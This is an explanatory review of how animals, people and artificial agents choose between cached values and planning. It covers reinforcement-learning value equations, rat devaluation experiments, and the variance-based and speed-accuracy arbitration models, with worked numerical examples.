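# How agents with limited computation choose between cached values and planning

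## Cached values, planning and the question of which to use

An agent, whether a rat, a person or a computer program, can judge its possible actions in two ways. It can look up a cached value, which is a stored estimate of the long-run reward of an action or situation, without working out any consequences. Or it can plan, using a model of the world to simulate what would follow an action and compute its value at the moment of choice. Drummond and Niv give an everyday example of both in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*. Someone who has just moved house can plan a new route home from work, but may turn off towards the old address when deep in conversation with a friend.

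Caching is fast, but the stored value can be wrong, particularly after something has changed. Planning adapts to change but takes time and computation. Psychologists describe this as the contrast between habitual and goal-directed behaviour. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, trace it to a dispute in the first half of the twentieth century over what a rat learns in a maze. One camp held that the rat only connects stimuli to responses. Edward Tolman held that it forms a map. His evidence included rats that had explored a maze without finding food and, when food later appeared, learned the way to it faster than rats new to the maze. Computer scientists call control model-free when cached values or cached action tendencies guide behaviour, and model-based when planning does. Arbitration is the process that determines which of the two guides a given choice.

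### States, rewards and long-run value

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn from experience to earn reward, provides the vocabulary for making this exact. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the standard set-up, in which an agent and the world interact in steps. At each step the agent is in a state, which is its situation described fully enough that knowing more about the past wouldn't help predict the future. The agent takes an action, then receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

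What the agent tries to maximize is reward over the long run, which may mean passing up reward now. Researchers call the long-run total the return, and they usually discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step counts for $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the next reward counts.

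The value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy from then on. The second half of that definition matters, since fetching a ladder is worth very little to someone who will then leave it leaning against the wall. It also makes values recursive. Everything in the return after the first reward is itself a (discounted) return, so the value of an action now depends on the values of the actions open to the agent next. For an agent that always goes on to act as well as possible, the value $q(s,a)$ of action $a$ in state $s$ satisfies

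$$q(s,a) = \sum_{s',r} p(s',r \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

where $p(s',r \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$ with reward $r$. To get the value of an action, take each thing that might happen next, add its reward to the discounted value of the best action available afterwards, and average over the possibilities. This is the Bellman optimality equation for action values.

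An agent that had the correct $q$ for every state and action would need no model of the world. It could pick the action with the largest value because, as *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out, the action values already cache the results of every one-step search. But the correct values are hard to compute. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, and by the chapter's estimate the fastest computers would need thousands of years to compute them for backgammon. Real agents therefore have to approximate $q$, and caching and planning are best seen as two ways of doing so.

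### Learning a value and working one out

A cached value comes from experience, by way of prediction errors. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the number the agent has stored. After acting, the agent has a slightly better-informed estimate: the reward it has just received plus the stored value of the best action in its new state. The prediction error is the gap between the two,

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

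and the agent moves $Q(s,a)$ by some fraction $\alpha$ of that gap.

The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* applies the same rule to travel times, using the example of a drive home from work. Twenty minutes into the trip, the driver leaves the highway and expects to need 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later the driver is behind a slow truck and expects to need another 10. The better-informed estimate of the time home from the exit is therefore 20 minutes, so the error is 5, and with $\alpha$ at one half the stored estimate rises from 15 to 17.5. The drive from the exit ends up taking 23 minutes. A learner that waited for this outcome would have made a larger correction, 4 minutes, but only on arrival. The drawback of learning early is that one estimate is corrected using another, which may itself be wrong. Dolan and Dayan cite much evidence that brief changes in the activity of dopamine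 neurons signal an error of this kind.

An agent that plans uses a model to predict the likely next state and reward for each action. It can learn the transitions by tracking which states follow which, even when there is no reward. To value an action, it expands the right-hand side of the equation step by step into a tree of possible futures and adds up the rewards along the branches. With four actions in every state, looking ten steps ahead means $4^{10}$ action sequences, a little over a million. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, add that searching deep trees is prone to error as well as computationally demanding, so a newly computed value is not necessarily better than a cached one.

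The two methods also differ in that a model stores outcomes and their worth separately, while a cached value combines them into one number. As Drummond and Niv explain, the agent therefore cannot later subtract the part of a cached value that a change has made obsolete. A driver who hears on the radio that a road is blocked can correct a map at once, but a cached value for taking that road does not change until the driver has taken it and suffered the delay.

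### The devaluation test

This lets experimenters tell the methods apart by observing behavior. They make an outcome less valuable after training and see whether the action that earned it declines at once. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then taught the experimental group an aversion to the food that pressing had earned, and the control group an aversion to the other food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that the experimenters created the aversion by pairing eating the food with illness, which they induced with lithium chloride injections. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing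 it now produced nothing.

The test depends on the lever delivering no food. If pressing had delivered the food the rats now had an aversion to, they could have learned a lower value for pressing through ordinary prediction errors, and both caching and planning would have led to less pressing. Without food, a rat has a reason to press less than the controls only if it connects the lever with the food and the food with its current value. The control group addresses the possibility that illness and a new aversion might reduce lever pressing in general. In both of the paper's experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls. Retraining afterwards confirmed that the two groups' aversions were similarly strong.

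Daw and colleagues diagram the lever task as a tree and as a cache. In the tree, pressing the lever leads to food in the tray, going to the tray leads to eating the food, and eating it gives a reward of 1. If the food is spoiled, that reward drops to 0, and so does the value of pressing when it is recomputed. The cache stores only a value of 1 for pressing, and nothing that happens to the food away from the lever can change it.

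So Adams and Dickinson's rats behaved like planners, but rats do not always do so. In the experiments that Daw and colleagues review, moderately trained rats pressed less after the food was devalued, while rats trained extensively on one lever for one food kept pressing.

Persistent pressing does not quite prove that a rat is using a cached value. In earlier work that Balleine and colleagues summarize, a single pairing of sucrose with illness reduced lever pressing only in rats that had since tasted the sucrose again. Rats without that second taste might have been planning with an outdated estimate of the sucrose's worth. Robert Rescorla did find a decline without re-tasting, and the difference may be due to how close the action is to the food. When Balleine and colleagues had thirsty rats perform two actions in sequence for sucrose, the second action declined whether or not the rats had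 tasted the sucrose again, but the first declined only if they had. Letting an animal taste and reject the food before the test removes much of the ambiguity.

### Instrumental value and the key

Pressing a lever has value to a rat because food follows. This is instrumental value, which something has only because it leads to something else the agent values. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* contrasts this with terminal value, which does not depend on further consequences. In its main example, a person wants to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia, who has a 0.9 chance of living with the drug and 0.3 without it. If her survival counts for 1 and her death for 0, the expected value of giving the drug is 0.9 and that of withholding it is 0.3. The person values the injection only as a way to save her, so if they came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would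 no longer want to give it but would still want to save her just as much.

"Instrumental" describes why a thing is worth having, and "cached" describes how the agent gets its estimate of that worth. If an agent works out the worth of its car keys from scratch every morning, that worth is instrumental but not cached.

Caching instrumental value still saves computation, which the essay argues is its only purpose. If having the car keys reliably leads to being able to drive, however the agent got them, a planner can aim at having the keys and leave the rest for later. Where that regularity fails, the agent should discard the stored value and compute the real one. In the essay's example, a person who needs to get into a car does not tear off the door with a steam shovel. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* similarly recommends rewarding a chess program for winning and not for taking pieces, because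 otherwise it may learn to take pieces even when that loses the game. Under the recommended design, the program still learns a value for taking a piece, but further experience can correct it.

Suppose an agent can either fetch a key that opens several rooms or take a longer route that needs no key. The key is valuable only because it opens the rooms. The agent has a cached value of 10 for fetching the key and 8 for taking the longer route. Calculating the value of one action by planning takes 1 second, and the agent earns 0.3 units of reward per second.

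If the cached values are right, the agent should fetch the key without planning. But suppose someone has changed the locks. An agent that knows this and plans will see that the key opens no doors, value fetching it at 0, and take the long way round. An agent that relies on its cache will fetch the useless key twice before its values favor the long way. To see why, let $\alpha$ be one half, ignore discounting, and let the stored value of trying the doors with the key in hand also be 10. On the first trip, the agent picks up the key and reaches a state with a stored value of 10, as it expected. There is no prediction error, so the value of fetching the key doesn't change. The doors then fail to open, and the value of trying them falls to 5. On the second trip, picking up the key produces an error of $5 - 10 = -5$, which lowers the value of fetching it to 7.5, below the 8 of the long way round.

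Planning both actions would have taken 2 seconds, in which the agent could have earned 0.6 units. That loss looks small compared with two wasted trips, but on days when nobody has touched the locks, planning gains the agent nothing in return. The agent has to decide whether to plan without knowing whether anyone has touched them.

### Predicting which method an agent will use

The task is to predict when an agent will rely on cached values and when it will plan, given the tasks it faces and its computing limits. Daw and colleagues propose that the more certain estimate should guide the choice, so predicting it requires comparing the uncertainty of the agent's cached values with that of the values planning would produce. Planning takes time, so the prediction also depends on whether one more computation is likely to improve the choice enough to justify the delay. The agent can also stop planning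 partway and use cached values for everything further on, so a full prediction includes how deep it will look. Which cached values are available depends on what the agent chose to cache earlier. Deciding how to decide also uses computation, so something has to keep the agent from an endless regress of decisions about deciding. A prediction that covers all of this can then be tested against evidence from people, animals and trained AI systems.

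An agent with unlimited computation would never have to store a value for the key, because it could work out the key's worth from the rooms each time. Actual agents have limited computation, which may force even very capable ones to cache the value of things that matter only as means. If so, they will sometimes keep pursuing those things after the reason for wanting them has gone. But caching such values may be only a convenience, which an agent could do without if it had a good enough model, or a good enough sense of when to consult it.

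## Comparing the uncertainty of cached values and of planning

In the theory that Daw and colleagues published in 2005, a caching system and a planning system each estimate the value of every available action, along with their own uncertainty about it. The agent then uses the value from whichever system is less uncertain. Even when the agent cannot tell whether its environment has changed, it can still track how far off each estimate is likely to be.

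### The variance rule

The theory uses a simplified version of the lever task. Reward is either 1 or 0, so the value of an action is the probability that it eventually leads to reward. Each system holds a probability distribution over that value. A narrow distribution means the system is fairly certain, and a wide one means that many values remain possible. The measure of width is the variance, which is the expected squared error of the estimate. For action $a$ in state $s$, the agent uses

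$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} \bar{Q}_{\text{plan}}(s,a) & \text{if } V_{\text{plan}}(s,a) < V_{\text{cache}}(s,a) \\ \bar{Q}_{\text{cache}}(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the mean of a system's distribution and $V$ its variance. The agent makes this comparison separately for each action, so it may end up weighing a planned value for one action against a cached value for another. It then picks actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. Better actions are more likely, and a larger $\beta$ makes the agent stick more closely to the best one.

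Uncertainty in this sense is different from risk. Take a lever that delivers food on half of all presses, and a rat that starts out treating every payoff probability as equally likely. If it gets food on one of its first two presses, its best estimate is 0.5, with a variance of 0.05. After food on 50 of 100 presses the estimate is still 0.5, but the variance has fallen to about 0.002. The next press is as much of a gamble as ever, but the rat now knows the odds. (The distributions in this example are Beta distributions, the same kind that the theory uses. Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller (2013), in *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, restate it in equations.)

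The cache stores a distribution over the value of each action in each state and, after every step, revises it to agree with the distributions stored for the next state. The planner represents uncertainty about the world itself, with distributions over where each action leads and which end states give reward. It searches through these possible worlds to compute a distribution over the value of each action.

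### Why the advantage can pass from planning to the cache

When experience is scarce, planning has lower variance than caching because it makes fuller use of each observation. Once the agent adds a new fact to its model, its next search applies that fact to every state from which it could reach the affected place. Cached values carry new information back only one step per visit, so the agent with the changed locks had to fetch the useless key twice before the value of fetching it fell.

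With more experience, cached values can become as certain as the values found by planning. Daw and colleagues use the limits of search to explain how they can become more certain. In a realistic world, a planner cannot follow every branch of the tree, so it has to prune, or explore only some of the paths, and it may miss rewards or dangers on the others. The theory adds some variance for each step of search to represent all such errors, without modeling pruning in detail. It adds no variance for reading a value from the cache.

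Neither variance falls to zero, because both systems allow for the possibility that the task will change. Old observations count for less and less, so the agent never has more than a limited stock of relevant ones. Simon and Daw, in *Environmental statistics and the trade-off between model-based and TD learning in humans*, give a formula for the uncertainty that remains in a simple case. Suppose the true value drifts at random, with variance $\sigma^2$ per step, and the agent observes it with noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$. Even if the agent learns at the best possible rate, the variance of its estimate settles at

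$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2 + \sigma\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 4\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

$U$ is 2 when the drift variance is 1 and the noise variance is 2, and 0 when there is no drift. A permanent shortage of relevant observations raises the cache's uncertainty more than the planner's, because the cache learns less from each one. The cache is therefore less uncertain than the planner only if search noise outweighs this difference, which is more likely for actions many steps away from reward.

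In the key example, suppose the cached value of fetching the key starts with a variance of 16, which halves every ten trips until it levels off at 1. Planning takes three steps of search (picking up the key, unlocking a door, entering the room). Assume the planner already knows the building as well as it ever will. Its variance is 0.5 for what it still doesn't know, plus 0.5 of search noise for each step, for a total of 2. The agent uses planning on the early trips, when the cached variance is higher. The two variances are equal after thirty trips, and from then on the agent uses the cached value. At the door with the key in hand, the agent has only two steps left to search, so planning has a variance of 1.5. If the cached variance for unlocking the door falls on the same schedule, the agent switches to the cached value later there.

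### The findings in rats

Daw and colleagues ran their model 250 times on the lever task. Both systems began with the same uncertainty. Early in training, planning had the lower variance for both actions. With more training, the cache came to have the lower variance for pressing the lever, which needs one more step of search than going to the tray, but planning still had the lower variance for going to the tray. Devaluing the food made the simulated animal press less after moderate training but not after extensive training. It reduced visits to the tray in both cases.

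The lever result matches a finding that Adams reported in 1982 and others have replicated in rats, though researchers have had trouble producing the same shift in people. The evidence about the tray is weaker. In an experiment by Killcross and Coutureau, overtrained rats still went to the tray less after devaluation, but the difference was significant only when the analysis pooled normal rats with two groups that had brain lesions. Few other studies have reported how often overtrained rats visit the tray. Still, Daw and colleagues cite studies of re-tasting in which actions nearer the reward adjusted to devaluation more readily.

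Overtraining also failed to produce habits in rats that had learned two actions for two different foods. When Daw and colleagues simulated this, the animal's experience was spread over more states and actions, so each cached value rested on fewer recent observations. Because old observations expire, further training never made up for this, and planning still had the lower variance, even for the lever press. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) point out in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* that the simulation offers both actions at once, whereas most of the experiments trained and tested them in separate sessions. They know of one experiment that gave rats a choice between a lever for food pellets and a lever for sucrose. Even after extensive training, those rats avoided the lever whose outcome the experimenters had devalued.

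Lesion studies are good evidence for the assumption that there are two separate systems, but they do not show that variance decides between them. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learned to press the lever fairly normally, but their pressing stayed sensitive to devaluation despite overtraining. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, kept pressing for devalued food even after only moderate training. So each system can control behavior when the other is impaired. Inactivating the infralimbic cortex, another prefrontal area, made overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again, so they had apparently kept the ability to plan after pressing became a habit.

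The theory makes a more distinctive claim about why some rats press less for a devalued food only after tasting it again. The usual explanation is that the rat needs the second taste to learn the food's new value. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, propose that the planning system lowers its estimate of the value immediately, but that this estimate is uncertain because the rat has never tasted the food in its devalued state. The uncertainty carries over to every action that leads to the food. The cache's uncertainty is stored and doesn't change, so the cache takes control of any action for which planning had been only slightly more certain. Tasting the food reduces the planner's uncertainty and returns control to it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by lesioning the caching system. If Daw and colleagues are right, the lesioned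 rats should press less without having to taste the food again.

Daw and colleagues showed in simulations that the variance rule can produce the patterns observed in rats, given a suitable amount of search noise. They did not try to fit the numbers in the rat data.

### Using prediction errors as a measure of reliability

Calculating a variance over possible worlds takes a lot of computation, and a cache would be of little use if choosing between it and planning took as much computation as planning itself. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) proposed a substitute that takes less computation, which Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) describe and extend in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*. The agent keeps a running record of each system's recent prediction errors. These are the reward prediction errors from which the cache learns and, for planning, state prediction errors,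 which are larger the less the agent expected to reach its current state. The agent treats a system as reliable when its recent errors are small.

In this version control shifts gradually. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, give the equation for $P$, the weight on planning:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = k_{\text{plan}}(1-P) - k_{\text{cache}}P$$

Control moves towards planning at a rate $k_{\text{plan}}$, which rises as the cache becomes less reliable, and back towards the cache at a rate $k_{\text{cache}}$, which rises as planning becomes less reliable. If these rates stay at 0.3 and 0.1, the weight on planning, $P$, settles at $0.3/(0.3+0.1) = 0.75$. The agent then uses this weight to average the two values. If planning gives the key a value of 0 after the locks are changed and the cache still gives it 10, the average is $0.75 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 10 =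 2.5$, well below the value of taking the long way round, which is 8.

Lee and colleagues tested this on people in a brain scanner, who made two choices in a row to win a coin. In some blocks, a choice led to one state 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. In others, the two states were equally likely, which makes planning hard. Some blocks also required a coin of a particular color, and the color changed from trial to trial, which gave people a reason to plan. Activity in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on both sides of the brain, tracked the reliability of both systems. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* later reported an overlapping area on the right when people weighed what they had learned from others against what they had learned themselves, so the region may not be specific to caching and planning.

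In their 2024 study, Kim and colleagues gave the same task to 30 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 30 without it. The patients relied more on cached values, and in the fitted model this was due to greater uncertainty in their planning. They also showed weaker coupling between the prefrontal region and the putamen, a part of the striatum involved in habits, and the coupling was weakest in those with the most severe compulsions. These correlations are consistent with the idea that the prefrontal region arbitrates between cached values and planning, but they cannot establish it.

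Reliability also does not seem to fully explain how people choose between cached values and planning. In a 2019 experiment, Kim and colleagues varied the predictability of the transitions and whether the second choice had two or four options. People tended to plan more when they had more options, although the researchers had expected them to rely more on cached values. They fell back on cached values only when the task was both complex and unpredictable.

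Unlike the variance rule, the substitute can make an accurate model count as unreliable. When the possible next states are equally likely, an agent that knows the odds still has large state prediction errors, because it can't tell which state will come next. The distinction between uncertainty and risk is therefore partly lost. State prediction errors also don't reflect mistakes in the search, which are the reason cached values can be chosen over planning in the original theory.

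### Where the variance rule goes wrong

The rule ignores the time that planning takes. An agent can compare the two variances only after planning has produced one of them, so it has to plan at every choice, even if it then uses the cached value. In the key example, an experienced agent would give up 0.6 units of reward to plan both routes and then ignore the result. Boedecker and colleagues object that if caching does not speed up decisions, it is unclear why a habit system should have evolved. Keramati and colleagues observe that the rule also predicts no change in response time with training. But rats at a junction in a maze often pause and look from one path to the other, and they do this much less after a lot of practice.

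Ignoring a plan can lead to bad choices when the world has changed. Suppose the experienced agent hears about the new locks. Planning now gives the key a value of 0, with a variance of 2, while the cache still gives 10, with a variance of 1. Because the cache has the lower variance, the agent fetches the key, even though it has just worked out that the key opens nothing. This may describe an overtrained rat accurately, but it makes poor use of a plan the agent has already computed.

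The variance rule also ignores whether better information would change the choice. Early in training, the cached value of the key is 10, with a variance of 16 (a standard deviation of 4). If the long way round is worth 8 and the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 31% chance that the key is the worse option. If the long way is worth only 1, the chance is about 1%, so planning is very unlikely to change the choice. Under the variance rule, the agent plans in both cases. Keramati and colleagues derive a test from this, in which rats are trained extensively to choose between two levers whose outcomes differ greatly in value. The variance rule predicts that the rats will remain sensitive to devaluation, whereas a rule that takes the gap between the values into account predicts that they will form a habit. Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this.

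The assumed search noise is the weakest part of the theory, since without it the late switch to the cache disappears. Simon and Daw show this for an action that leads with equal probability to one of two places, whose rewards differ by $d$. A planner that knows the odds can track the two rewards separately and average them. A model-free learner sees a mixture of the two, and the extra scatter acts like noise, so its variance settles at

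$$U_{\text{free}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2 + \sigma\sqrt{\sigma^2 + d^2 + 4\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

With the earlier numbers and $d = 4$, this variance is 3, while the planner's is 2. No choice of numbers makes it smaller than the planner's. In the key example, if search noise were 0.1 per step instead of 0.5, planning would have a variance of 0.8. The cache's variance levels off at 1, so the agent would never switch to the cache. To predict when a new agent will switch, one would need to measure its search noise independently. Keramati and colleagues call the added noise ad hoc.

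Simon and Daw also ran an experiment in which 50 people each made 500 choices for rewards of up to five coins. People whose rewards drifted faster relied less on model-free learning, and people whose rewards were noisier relied less on planning. Both results agree with their calculation that planning is most advantageous when the world changes quickly and observations are clear. The results are some evidence that people respond to the relative accuracy of the two methods, but the experiment did not vary search noise, so it did not test the explanation of the late switch.

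Daw and colleagues recognized how much depends on this assumption. In their chapter, they explain that the cache can win, even though unlimited search is more accurate, because they assume search is limited. They also suggest that planning could be modelled with a faster rate of change in the world than caching, which would keep its estimates more uncertain however much experience the agent has. In their better-known paper, they write that the "true reason for multiple controllers" in their theory is "the computational intractability of the complete Bayesian solution". Search noise therefore represents a shortage of computing power. In the chapter, they suggest that the theory could instead include this shortage directly, as a penalty for energy or computation that grows with each step of search. For a deep enough search, the penalty could exceed what the agent would lose by relying on a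 less accurate cache.

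## Charging planning for the time it takes

In 2011 Keramati and colleagues replaced the fixed search noise with a penalty measured in reward lost to delay. In their model, reading a cached value takes no time, while planning takes time for each action the agent evaluates. The agent plans only if it expects the improvement in its choice to be worth more than the reward it could have earned in that time. It makes this estimate before planning, so it saves the time whenever it decides not to plan.

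### The value of perfect information

As in the variance rule, the caching system stores a distribution for the value of each action, here a normal one (a bell curve). Suppose the agent could learn an action's true value, $x$, before choosing. This would help only if it changed the choice, which can happen in two ways. The action that looked best may turn out to be worse than the runner-up, or some other action may turn out to be better than the one that looked best. If $\bar{Q}_1$ and $\bar{Q}_2$ are the cached means of the best and second-best actions, the gain is

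$$G(a,x) = \begin{cases} \bar{Q}_2 - x & \text{if } a \text{ looked best and } x < \bar{Q}_2 \\ x - \bar{Q}_1 & \text{if } a \text{ did not look best and } x > \bar{Q}_1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the key example, the mean values are 10 for fetching the key and 8 for the long way round. If fetching the key is really worth 5, an agent that finds this out takes the long way instead and gains $8 - 5 = 3$. If fetching the key is really worth 15, the agent gains nothing by finding out, because it was going to fetch the key anyway.

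The agent doesn't know $x$, but its cached distribution gives the probability of each possible $x$. The average gain, weighted by those probabilities, is the value of perfect information, or VPI. Dearden, Friedman and Russell, in *Bayesian Q-learning*, used this measure to decide when an agent should try out an uncertain action in the world. Keramati and colleagues use it to decide when an agent should think about one. For a normal distribution the average has a simple formula, so the agent can compute it quickly:

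$$\text{VPI} = \sigma\,\varphi(d/\sigma) - d\,\Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the action's cached value, and $d$ is the gap between its mean and the highest mean among the other actions. The function $\varphi(x)$ gives the height of the standard bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ gives the area under the curve to the left of $x$. With a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, the VPI of fetching the key is $4 \times 0.352 - 2 \times 0.309$, or about 0.79.

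### The price of a second

The opportunity cost of planning is $\bar{R}\tau$, where $\tau$ is the time planning takes and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward the agent earns per unit of time. The agent tracks $\bar{R}$ with a running average that moves a small fraction of the way (2% in the simulations) towards each new reward. In the key example, planning one action takes 1 second and the agent earns an average of 0.3 units of reward per second, so the opportunity cost is 0.3 units.

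Keramati and colleagues derive the reward lost to planning time from the agent's aim of maximizing discounted reward. Suppose an agent earns 0.3 units per second and discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per second. All its future rewards together are worth about $0.3/(1-0.99) = 30$. A one-second delay multiplies that total by 0.99, reducing it by about 0.3. The result is exact only as the discount factor approaches 1.

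The agent plans the value of action $a$ if $\text{VPI}(a) > \bar{R}\tau$ and otherwise uses the cached mean. It applies the rule to each action separately. For fetching the key, the results are:

| Cached means (key, long way) | Standard deviation for the key | VPI | Cost | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.3 | planning |
| 10 and 8 | 1 | 0.0085 | 0.3 | cache |
| 10 and 10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.3 | planning |
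| 10 and 1 | 4 | 0.017 | 0.3 | cache |

The variance rule would pick the opposite method in the last two rows. The agent plans when choosing between two equally good routes, even though it is fairly sure about both. It relies on its cached value for the key, despite being very unsure about it, if the alternative is bad enough.

The reward an agent gives up while planning also affects when habits form. If the cached variance starts at 16 and halves every ten trips, as before, the VPI of fetching the key falls below 0.3 after about fourteen trips, and the agent switches to cached values then instead of after thirty trips, as it did under the variance rule. An agent that earned 0.6 units per second elsewhere would switch after about five trips. Doubling every reward, including those at stake in the present choice, would change nothing, since the VPI and the reward given up would both double.

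Keramati and colleagues suggest that the brain represents the average reward by the steady background level of dopamine, rather than by the brief bursts that signal prediction errors. If so, raising that level should make an animal deliberate less. They also point out a weakness in using a running average. A hungry animal's time is presumably worth more than a sated one's, but when an animal becomes hungry, the average does not change until it has earned some rewards in that state.

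### Simulations of rats and people

The first simulation used the lever task. Pressing the lever and then going to the tray earned a reward of 1, and devaluation changed this to −1. After 40 training trials, the VPI still exceeded the reward the simulated rat would forgo by taking time to plan, so it was planning. It pressed less as soon as the food was devalued, and chose the lever and the tray equally often. The drop was modest because the simulated rat chose somewhat randomly and never pressed the lever in more than about 60% of its choices. It stopped planning after roughly 100 trials, when the VPI fell below the forgone reward, so devaluation after 240 trials had no immediate effect.

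The overtrained rat's habit eventually broke down. With no food arriving during the test, the average reward fell towards zero, so the rat gave up little reward by taking time to plan. The cached values of the two actions also moved closer together, and the VPI rose until the rat began planning again. The model therefore predicts that an overtrained animal will become slower to respond some time after devaluation, while a moderately trained one will be equally slow before and after.

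Viejo, Girard and Khamassi (2016), in *[Re] Speed/accuracy trade-off between the habitual and the goal-directed process*, rewrote the model in Python and reproduced this devaluation result. Their reimplementation does not cover the other simulations.

Keramati and colleagues also simulated a choice between two levers that delivered different but equally valuable foods. Even after 240 trials, the simulated rat still planned and avoided the lever whose food had lost its value, as real rats did. The cached values never became fully certain, and because their means were equal, a little uncertainty was enough to keep the VPI above the reward lost by taking time to plan.

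Two further simulations concerned reaction times in people. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, people learned whether to touch a screen in response to each of two symbols, and the experimenters then reversed the rule without warning. People took longer to start responding while they were working out a rule than while they were applying it. The model behaves the same way. After the reversal, its cached values take some trials to become uncertain enough to make planning worthwhile. People's movements, once begun, took the same time throughout, which Keramati and colleagues take as a sign that people were deliberating rather than generally hesitant.

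The model fits the effect of the number of options less well. In unpracticed people, reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of options (Hick's law), so going from two options to four adds as much time as going from four to eight. In the model, each option adds the same amount of planning time, so going from four to eight adds twice as much as going from two to four. The logarithmic rise suggests that people do not evaluate every option in turn at a fixed time per option. The model does reproduce the effect of practice, after which the number of options no longer affects reaction time.

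### Testing the rule against the variance rule

The two rules disagree most clearly when two options differ greatly in value, because only the speed-accuracy rule then predicts a habit after extensive training. Relevant evidence comes from *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* (Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed, 2020), in which 20 rats chose between a lever for saccharin-sweetened water and a lever for an injection of cocaine. The rats chose cocaine only 27% of the time. The researchers then devalued the saccharin for half of the rats, first by letting them drink their fill and later by pairing it with illness. Both methods made the rats drink much less saccharin, but neither reduced their pressing on the saccharin lever in a test without rewards.

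An earlier experiment had a similar outcome even though the levers still delivered their rewards. Vandaele, Vouillac-Mendoza and Ahmed (2019), in *Inflexible habitual decision-making during choice between cocaine and a nondrug alternative*, found that thirsty rats preferred water to cocaine and at first kept choosing it when they were no longer thirsty. In the first six sessions with free water, they left the water undrunk about half the times they chose it. They came to prefer cocaine only with repeated sessions.

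These results fit the speed-accuracy rule, because rats usually go on planning when they choose between two foods of similar value. But the experiments differed from the earlier ones in more than the gap in value. Cocaine can itself promote habits, and so can a lever that appears at the start of each trial and retracts at the end. Vandaele and colleagues suggest a better test, diluting the saccharin until rats like it about as much as cocaine. If the gap in value explains the results, the rats should then respond to devaluation.

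The rules also make different predictions when two levers deliver the same food. Because the levers' values are identical, the speed-accuracy rule predicts that planning will continue however long training lasts. The variance rule allows planning either to continue or to give way to cached values, which may become certain enough to control choice when there is only one food to learn about.

Keramati and colleagues propose another test of their model. Experimenters would train rats to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze, but only moderately, so that the rats still plan. They would then place the rats directly in that arm a few times, with the food missing or arriving at random. This would make the planner less certain without changing the cached value of either turn. Finally, the rats would start from the opposite end of the maze, where they need the opposite turn to reach the same arm.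 The speed-accuracy rule does not depend on the planner's uncertainty, so it predicts that the rats will still head for that arm. If they repeated the old turn instead, the model would be wrong.

### When planning gives imperfect answers

The rule assumes that planning reveals an action's true value. Keramati and colleagues defend this assumption for most devaluation experiments, where the animals have tasted the devalued food again before the test and know what it is worth. They acknowledge that it fails when a task is entirely new or its rule has just been reversed. Their simulated planner doesn't fully meet the assumption either, since it searches only three steps ahead and then uses a cached value. Boedecker and colleagues, who use the same rule, concede that the term "perfect information" is somewhat inaccurate.

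The key example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose planning gives an estimate with a variance $v$, and its errors are independent of those in the cache. The agent should then combine the two estimates, and its best guess will move less than it would if planning revealed the truth. The value of planning follows from the same formula, with $\sigma$ replaced by

$$\tilde{\sigma} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + v}}.$$

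Let $v$ be 2, the variance of the key agent's planner in the earlier example. Early in training, with a cached standard deviation of 4 and means of 10 and 8, the value of planning falls only from 0.79 to 0.71, and the agent should still plan. With equal means and a standard deviation of 1, it falls from 0.40 to 0.23. That is less than 0.3, the value of the time planning takes, so the agent should now use its cache. The prediction that equally good options keep an agent planning indefinitely therefore holds only if the planner is accurate, which here means a variance below about 0.77.

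The error is greatest at the start of a new task, when the cached values are very uncertain. The VPI is therefore high, but the planner may have no information about the task either. Keramati and colleagues accept that their agent wastes time deliberating when it would do better to try actions at random. They expect the waste to be brief, because a planner learns quickly and animals can often see how an unfamiliar place is laid out.

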